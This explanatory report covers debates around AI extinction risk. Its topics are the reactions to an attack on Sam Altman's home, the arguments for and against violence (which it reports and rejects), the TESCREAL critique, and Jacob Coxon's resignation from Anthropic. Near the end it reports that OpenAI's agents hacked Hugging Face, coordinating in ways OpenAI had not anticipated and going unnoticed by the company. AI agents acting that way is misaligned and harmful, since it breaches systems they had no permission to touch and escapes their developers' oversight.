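The main organisations condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI, whose former leader had caused OpenAI's lockdown five months earlier, said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever", as Common Dreams reports. It added that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with the group was involved. Yudkowsky responded with a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*,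 arguing that private violence could not achieve what he wanted from governments.

Much of the public applause came from people with no visible connection to the AI risk community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Instagram users, many under their full names, asking where they could contribute to a bail fund. It compares them with the people who made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Mowshowitz found these comments the most frightening reaction and thought they had nothing to do with existential risk. Surveys support him somewhat. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, generally because they worry about things like automation at work and damage to relationships. A few comment sections are a poor measure of public opinion, but they suggest that people can cheer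 an attack on an AI executive without worrying about extinction.

Altman published a photograph of his husband and their young child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

### The argument from high stakes to violence

The Dossier argues that people who expect AI to end civilisation have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". The full argument runs as follows:

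1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Petitions, protests and legislation are failing to stop it.
3. The greater a harm, the more extreme the action that is justified to prevent it.
4. Attacking the people who build AI would help to prevent the harm.
5. Attacks on those people are therefore justified.
6. Some of those who accept the warning will reach the same conclusion and act on it, so the warning itself radicalises people.

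Critics seldom state the fourth step, although the conclusion depends on it. The Dossier accepts that the condemnations sound sincere, but says they leave open what believers should do if democracy turns out to be too slow.

Some people conclude from this argument that the AI risk community is dangerous and should stop talking about extinction. Others conclude that the community is insincere, because people who truly believed the warning would already be attacking data centres. Mowshowitz collected many taunts of the second kind, including one telling Holly Elmore to bomb a data centre if stopping AI mattered so much to her. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post from the day of the attack, says that such calls for violence had been appearing online for years and had not come from people worried about extinction.

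Someone who keeps hearing the taunt that only a coward would stop at writing articles might turn to violence to prove they aren't one. In the wine-tasting experiment by Willer and colleagues, people who feared looking insincere attacked dissenters to prove their sincerity. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he wanted to show he was sincere, but there is no evidence that he had read any of the taunts.

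### Moral limits

The simplest reply is to reject the third step. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that attacks like the one on Altman are "morally wrong", and that PauseAI avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its cause. The Dossier assumes that people who worry about AI are utilitarians, who judge an act only by its results. Many are, especially in effective altruism. But a person can expect extinction without being a utilitarian, just as a surgeon can badly want to save five patients and still refuse to kill a sixth for the organs.

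A critic can answer that most people make exceptions to their moral rules when enough lives are at stake, and extinction threatens everyone's. Yudkowsky cannot reply that force is always wrong, because his TIME article asked governments to risk a nuclear exchange. When people on X asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked, he said no and linked to his old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it he argues that people are too good at persuading themselves that a harmful act is necessary, so they do better to keep the rule against such acts even when an exception looks right. This argument holds even if the rule has real exceptions, as long as people are bad at recognising them. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, his case illustrates the danger of leaving the decision to individuals.

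Some readers were uneasy that so many condemnations focused on whether violence works. Mowshowitz explained that almost everyone already agrees violence is immoral, so people spend their time on the less obvious point. He also complained about critics who treat "it wouldn't work" as a confession that the speaker would use violence if it did work.

### Whether violence would work

Even a strict utilitarian needs the fourth step, which is the weakest. If Altman had died, OpenAI would still have had its staff, models and computers, and its rivals would have carried on. Attacking one executive also does nothing to bring about the international control of AI chips that Yudkowsky wants. He thinks people assume that a terrible act must achieve something because it is terrible, and says, "You can kill one hundred puppies and still not save your kid."

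A reader thought the comparison with puppies and cancer missed how an attacker thinks. Nobody believes that puppies cause cancer, but Altman does influence the pace of AI, so an attacker might expect his death to slow it down. The reader instead compared the attacker to someone who tries to end cancer by bombing nuclear power plants, choosing a target associated with the danger without working out what would happen next.

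*You can't trust violence* predicts that an attack would help critics discredit the movement and help governments justify a crackdown on dissent. Governments might also begin to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. High stakes make these side effects more important. Nate Soares wrote that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the same point with an example: even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98 per cent, an act that raises it to 99 is a catastrophe. In a world of about eight billion people, one percentage point means 80 million expected deaths. The size of the danger therefore gives nobody a reason for violence unless they already have good grounds to think that violence would reduce it.

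The statistical evidence is less decisive than Yudkowsky implied when he wrote that the numbers show nonviolent movements succeeding more often. Activists often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found this in campaigns for independence or a change of regime, which are very different from a campaign to regulate an industry. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.12. These experiments show that peaceful protest helps a cause, but they do not establish whether violence damages it or has no effect.

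Another reader objected that such experiments leave out intimidation, which sometimes makes people give in to violent groups, and that academics may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Others mentioned the American and Russian revolutions, but Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to countries with functioning police, which one of his defenders said excludes both. Wasow's study of the 1960s, which links violent protests to a swing towards the party of law and order, is more direct evidence of a backlash, but it concerned riots in many cities. The practical case against attacking AI executives depends partly on these studies, but mostly on the fact that companies and their rivals would survive it.

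### State force and private attacks

Critics have also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he wants governments to use force against illegal data centres. He answers that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company that knows the law can avoid force by obeying it. The law also binds every company at once, so none falls behind a rival by complying. The victim of a firebombing has no such rule to obey, and other companies remain free to continue their work.

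Several readers accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubted that states always provide it. One cited the English Parliament, which took up arms against Charles I because, in this reader's view, the king was breaking the rules. Another asked what people should do if the state refuses to act because the companies have bought too much influence. These are good objections to the idea that states are always in the right, but they do little to justify a lone attacker in San Francisco, who represents nobody and cannot bind anyone to a rule. Lawful means were also still available in April 2026. California had an AI safety law in force, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws only nine months earlier.

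Yudkowsky's essay complains about a fabricated quotation in which he proposes "nuking datacenters". A reader cited a real quotation in which Yudkowsky, asked to imagine a world that had survived, described the United States and China agreeing to a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another reader thought it unfair to leave out that Yudkowsky had since apologised for the example and explained that he was speaking off the cuff and not proposing a policy.

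### The duty to report a danger

Even if every reply so far is correct, the sixth step could still be true, because a desperate reader can act on a bad argument. Some critics concluded that people should stop saying that AI might end humanity. Mowshowitz quoted one who blamed "those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" and said it had to stop, but who did not discuss whether the idea was true.

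That omission is the main problem with the demand. If the danger is real, silence leaves everyone exposed to it to reduce a much smaller risk to a few people. People in the industry would also have to stay silent. Altman once said that a mistake with AI could mean "lights out for all of us", and Elon Musk has called it a fundamental risk to civilisation. A rule that allowed Altman to say such things but not Yudkowsky would be hard to defend on grounds of public safety, since far more people listen to Altman.

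But a duty to report a danger does not cover everything that people say about it. Mowshowitz asked others to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it. He accepted statements of probability and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" describes cause and effect without assigning moral blame. In practice the line is blurred, because a reader who believes the title can work out who is building it and blame them.

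### Evidence that apocalyptic language leads to violence

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that apocalyptic rhetoric can lead to violence. She says people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. They may also feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply. She blames the heads of AI companies as much as campaigners, because company heads issue frightening warnings while competition keeps them building AI.

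Her examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society, and Theodore Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs for nearly 20 years in a campaign against modern technology. All of them were violent, so they can show how apocalyptic ideas served violent people but not how often such ideas make people violent. She also includes the Zizians and says LaSota came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI, a claim the court record does not support.

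Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. It could still raise the risk, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. Showing that it does would require comparing rates of violence among believers and similar people who do not share the belief.

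Even if believers turned out to be more violent, or more tolerant of violence, there could be several reasons. The rhetoric might have changed them. People already attracted to violence might seek out apocalyptic ideas because they want a cause to fight for. Or something else, such as despair or mental illness, might lead people to both the beliefs and the violence. Moreno-Gama's case fits all three explanations. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, illness might explain why he attacked someone, and the ideas around him might explain why he chose Altman.

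A better test would give randomly chosen people the same forecast about AI, in either calm or apocalyptic language, and ask what actions they would accept. Neither Abrams nor The Dossier describes such an experiment. It could show whether wording changes attitudes, but it would reveal little about the very few people who go on to attack someone.

Other movements offer mixed evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe lead to violence. Climate campaigners have issued such warnings for decades, and Transformer notes that oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if the warnings reliably radicalised people. *You can't trust violence* reports that "ecoterrorism" has consisted mostly of arson and driving spikes into trees, which has injured some people. The same post admits that abortion is a counterexample, because people who bombed clinics said they were preventing the murder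 of unborn children.

The difference may be in how easily people can assign blame. Billions of people share responsibility for climate change, whereas the bombers believed they could name the killers and find them at work. AI is closer to abortion because a handful of well-known men run the leading companies. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly finds that violence against technologies has tended to follow when people believe a technology does concentrated harm, institutions offer no remedy, and particular people are visibly responsible. None of these conditions requires a belief in extinction. If the pattern holds for AI, accusations against named individuals are more worrying than high estimates of p(doom), and losing a job could motivate an attacker as easily as fear of superintelligence.

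### Softer language or lawful outlets

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism" and rely on facts instead of fear. This is good advice for people who exaggerate, but it does not help a researcher who has studied the evidence and concluded that everyone is likely to die, because that researcher believes the frightening claim is factual. Mowshowitz's advice is more usable because he tells people which accusations to drop and lets them keep their forecasts.

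The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, had already enforced a limit of this kind. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". An organisation would have reason to object to that sentence whether or not it believed that such language radicalises people. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

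PauseAI argues for lawful outlets because, without organised and peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer agrees that political organising gives people something better to do with their anger. Such organising is meant to counter the belief that lawful means have failed, as is PauseAI's message that a pause is "entirely achievable". Mowshowitz thought PauseAI should be more careful with this argument, and that its claim to be the peaceful path was the kind of talk that could inflame things further. An opponent could easily hear that claim as a warning of what will happen if PauseAI does not get its way.

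The claim is also convenient for PauseAI, which recruits the people it says it is calming. Nobody has tested the claim. Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's server for two years and, according to PauseAI, joined no campaign. Sam Kirchner helped found a protest group and still told a friend that it was too late for nonviolence.

Lawful campaigning also has to produce results if it is to be an outlet for anger about AI. After Altman asked people to calm down, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* listed what OpenAI had done to resist regulation. It had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. It had also sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena at the home of a man who campaigned for California's AI safety law. Platformer accepted that this was partly "working within the democratic process", but expected the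 public to become angrier the more OpenAI stifled regulation. Companies can therefore do something about the risk of violence that campaigners cannot, by letting lawful campaigning have an effect.

The two approaches are compatible, and PauseAI now combines respectful language with public campaigning. Both depend on reaching people before they turn to violence, which is easier in a small group that meets in person. Kirchner's colleagues had noticed the change in him, whereas PauseAI's moderators knew Moreno-Gama only from 34 messages. *You can't trust violence* was written by someone who had phoned AI companies' security teams in 2025 to warn them about Kirchner.

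## The TESCREAL critique and the quarrel with AI ethics researchers

Some people wanted less talk of extinction long before the attack on Altman's home, and for a different reason. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this view. The editors wanted attention on the risks AI already poses. Many AI ethics researchers agreed, because they believed warnings about superintelligence were taking money and attention from people AI was already harming.

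### Rivals for money and attention

AI ethics grew out of studies of products in everyday use. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), cites face-analysis software whose error rates depended on a person's race and sex, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Labour is another concern. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

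*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that each side makes about the other. Ethics researchers see the safety community as rich, well organised and good at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. They think its members come from too narrow a section of society to notice harms that fall mainly on minorities. Some ethics researchers also suffered professionally for raising such harms, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. Timnit Gebru, for example, lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

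Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger without an argument, calling it a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They say that if AI might escape human control, working only on bias is like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic.

The pause letter and the statement on extinction made the quarrel worse in 2023. They got the kind of publicity that ethics researchers had sought for years, and several signatories were building the technology themselves. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI three months after signing the pause letter. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said much the same when *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks described in Gebru's paper. Tegmark's remark is true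 of any cause of extinction, including an asteroid. It is a reason to neglect surveillance only if extinction is fairly likely and work on surveillance would get in the way of preventing it.

Competition for money and status only partly explains the split. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, traces it to two theories of knowledge. Safety researchers tend towards functionalism, which judges a system by what it does, so they trust benchmarks that score a model's answers. Ethics researchers lean towards constructivism, which holds that people build knowledge through experience and social life. They might care less about how accurately a hiring program picks good employees than about who decided what a good employee is. Researchers from the two groups can therefore disagree about whether an improvement in a model's scores is important.

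### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, turned the ethics researchers' suspicions into a theory. Torres introduced it to general readers in June 2023 in a Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Gebru and Torres published their academic paper in 2024.

Gebru and Torres begin the paper by questioning the goal of building AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the researchers who popularised the term described a program with its own thoughts and worries. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. According to the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They ask why so many people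 nonetheless treat building one as an obvious goal.

Their answer is a bundle of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's guide sets them out roughly as follows.

| Ideology | Central belief | Some of the people linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with longer lives and better minds | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and growth should expand without limit, guided by free markets | Max More, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
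| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world beyond comprehension | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important problems | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Dustin Moskovitz |
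| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres group the seven ideologies together because the same people and donors keep appearing across them. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who founded FTX.

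They then trace the bundle back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined that word in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging "fit" people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California sterilised people by force under such a programme from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres say that from the 1980s new genetic technologies inspired a second wave of eugenics, which presented enhancement as a personal choice.

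Gebru and Torres believe that the old prejudices survived. Their evidence includes an email in which Bostrom told the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 for using a racial slur in it, but Torres says he did not retract the claim. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, also described an internal scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ of 100.

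Finally, Torres argues that the people who want to build AGI and the people who fear it both expect it to determine whether humanity reaches a paradise of immortal minds spread across the universe. Accelerationists think AGI will probably deliver that future, whereas Yudkowsky thinks an AGI built today would kill everyone and prevent it. Gebru and Torres add that fear of AGI can also help its builders, by implying that the right people should build it first.

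Torres thinks the size of the promised future makes this worldview dangerous, and cites calculations by Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, then saves an average of 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The eight billion people alive today hardly count compared with that number. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI and replied that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population".

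### How good the argument is

An idea's ancestry cannot show that it is false. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and that doesn't discredit studies of algorithmic bias that use it. Whether a powerful AI would resist a shutdown depends on how such systems work, not on Huxley's politics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, tracing their complaints about end-times thinking to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, but those origins don't refute the complaints either.

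A movement's ancestry can still be a reason to look closely at its values. Cremer's account, if accurate, is more troubling than anything Huxley wrote, because it concerns what effective altruists did recently. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. A person can want AI to be safe while rejecting the belief that humanity's destiny is to build AGI.

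Brennan makes the strongest reply to the idea of a bundle in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who agree on little else, share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread among the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres calls anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies a TESCREAList, a test so loose that it covers both Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI is deadly, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it.

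*Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, a defence of the term, imagines several people who disagree fiercely over which kind of posthuman should inherit the universe but all take a posthuman future for granted. This fairly describes some disputes in Silicon Valley, but it does not fit someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence and has no interest in space.

Many people who fear AI fit none of the seven labels. Brennan and Globaia both say that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Even someone who cares only about people alive today would have reason to be alarmed. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction.

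Brennan first concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it more than about climate change. Later, Brennan says it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first explanation is better. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for slowing or halting technological innovation in general. As Brennan points out, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a moratorium without some threat of force, which Torres condemns in Yudkowsky's proposal.

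The critique is most convincing as a history of the AI companies. Several founders and early investors believed that AGI would transform the human condition. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Now that AI products earn large sums, companies might keep racing even if every transhumanist left, so the beliefs that started the race may do little to explain why it continues.

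### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms could be true even if Gebru and Torres were wrong about eugenics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords made a similar point, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article argues that neither side's picture of AI describes the harms facing the global South very well.

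Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then judged whether AI could cause various dangers, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

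Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the 0.12 increase could easily have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

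In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, which repeated the question with more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

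*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the study as proof that the distraction claim is false, but objects that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study. Gilardi concluded more modestly in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They provide little evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and they do not test the part of the complaint that matters most to ethics researchers, which is about money and policy. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment cannot spend the same money on auditing police software.

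Evidence about those resources is thinner. Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics research, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of all papers, although its share at conferences outside its own field had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Ethics research therefore grew alongside safety research, but it might have grown faster without it. The money spent on AI risk would not necessarily have gone to research on bias, since effective altruists might have bought malaria nets instead.

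The companies' own safety rules give the critics a better case. Most of the frameworks that leading AI developers publish set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. That might reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them, or the companies may think anti-discrimination law already covers the subject. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction can also suit companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and lets them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright or pay. This can happen even when the people giving the warning are sincere and correct.

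Campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction have their own reason to campaign on present harms too. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer problems, such as disruption to their jobs.

### Attempts at reconciliation

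*Views on AI aren't binary* is a later version of *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, the 2023 essay that treated the row over the pause letter as a conflict of identities. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps are partly stereotypes. Many people's views fit neither camp, and both sides want stronger regulation of AI companies, worry about competitive pressure, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

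They propose that governments make different departments responsible for different dangers, so that officials need not choose between them. They also encourage people to speak up when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own, because a concession from an unexpected person is more persuasive. They want critics to acknowledge their opponents' good faith and give people a way back, which is difficult if the charge is that a whole field is morally impure.

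The paper also shows how tense the quarrel had become. It withholds some of its references, partly to protect individuals, and does not name the people who commented on its drafts because the topic was so sensitive. It acknowledges that some researchers reject the idea of building bridges. Torres, at least, has sounded uninterested in compromise. When Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, asked why Torres had started a podcast, Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" but immediately called this too grandiose.

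In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of how often the two sides work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

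Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration reflects a few researchers having many co-authors. The headline figure also understates the overlap between the fields. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists.

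Researchers usually write with people in their own speciality, and the study did not compare this gap with those between other neighbouring fields, so it shows that the two groups are separate but not that they are hostile. Its practical suggestions do not depend on hostility. A single benchmark could test whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it for bias. Ethics researchers' experience of involving affected people in design could help to decide whose values an AI should follow.

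### Anti-Blackness and the scope of safety

Silva and Oduro revived the TESCREAL critique in November 2026 with the more specific charge that AI safety treats a harm as a catastrophe if it would reach white, bourgeois men, but treats harm to Black people as bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were the whole of humanity. They cite Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics to explain why, in their view, AI safety does the same.

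They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers. Of the 2,182 they classed as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They defined safety narrowly, much as the companies' frameworks do, and normally classed studies of social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper about racism in a chatbot was unlikely to count as safety research. They acknowledge the problem and separately checked the words each abstract uses for the harm. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. This is stronger evidence that researchers keep the subjects apart, but it cannot show that eugenics is the reason,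 because ordinary specialisation could produce the same pattern.

They also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. These figures fit poorly with the picture of a field obsessed with the apocalypse, though conference papers leave out much of the community's writing. Much of what researchers publish as AI safety is ordinary engineering that could be useful to either side.

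The most persuasive examples are harms caused by safety measures. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. The studies present these results as ethics research, but a filter that wrongly blocks people because of their dialect is a faulty safety measure by any definition. Companies could treat this as a safety failure without weakening their rules on weapons. Nvidia's safety framework already covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.

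## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash of autumn 2026

For three years, the debate over the TESCREAL critique involved mostly academics and journalists. In September 2026 the US government began attacking some of the beliefs that the critique targeted. Gebru and Torres had questioned building AGI at all, but the government wanted AI built faster. It was responding to a wave of public alarm that began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X.

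### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less careful.

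Coxon also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him denying that this was a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. Rob Bensinger had accused Anthropic's leaders of something similar in April, but Coxon had worked with the people he was describing.

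The rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, was more hopeful. Coxon thought American companies could agree on a common pace, and that recent warning shots, mainly the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, had made this easier. He thought avoiding a global race might take bigger sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises in Greek, he said events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

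Several colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

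Holly Elmore had argued that jobs at AI companies silence people, yet these three employees were blunter about extinction than many of the videos that safety groups sponsor. Coxon did not denounce his former colleagues when he asked them to reconsider their jobs. They agreed with much of what he said but did not resign. In a purity spiral, people demand that others cut ties, and nobody did that here. However, remarks by three safety researchers don't show how free other staff feel to speak, and Marks made clear that he was not speaking for the company.

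### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, far more eminent than any of them, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

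Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to anger about data centres. When Hinton left Google, they were hardly a political issue. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, according to polls, and by September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to believe the worst of it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* suggests other causes, including the Hugging Face attack and an AI's solution to a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for almost a century. Hubinger's and Marks's replies probably contributed too, because they made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

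Lichtenberg also considers an explanation that does not depend on the merits of the warning. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which account shares a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. Because this was a single event with several plausible causes, nobody can say how much each contributed.

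Unlike the other causes, the Hugging Face attack also bears on whether the warning was true. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The attack is a small example of developers losing control of their own system, though it is far from extinction.

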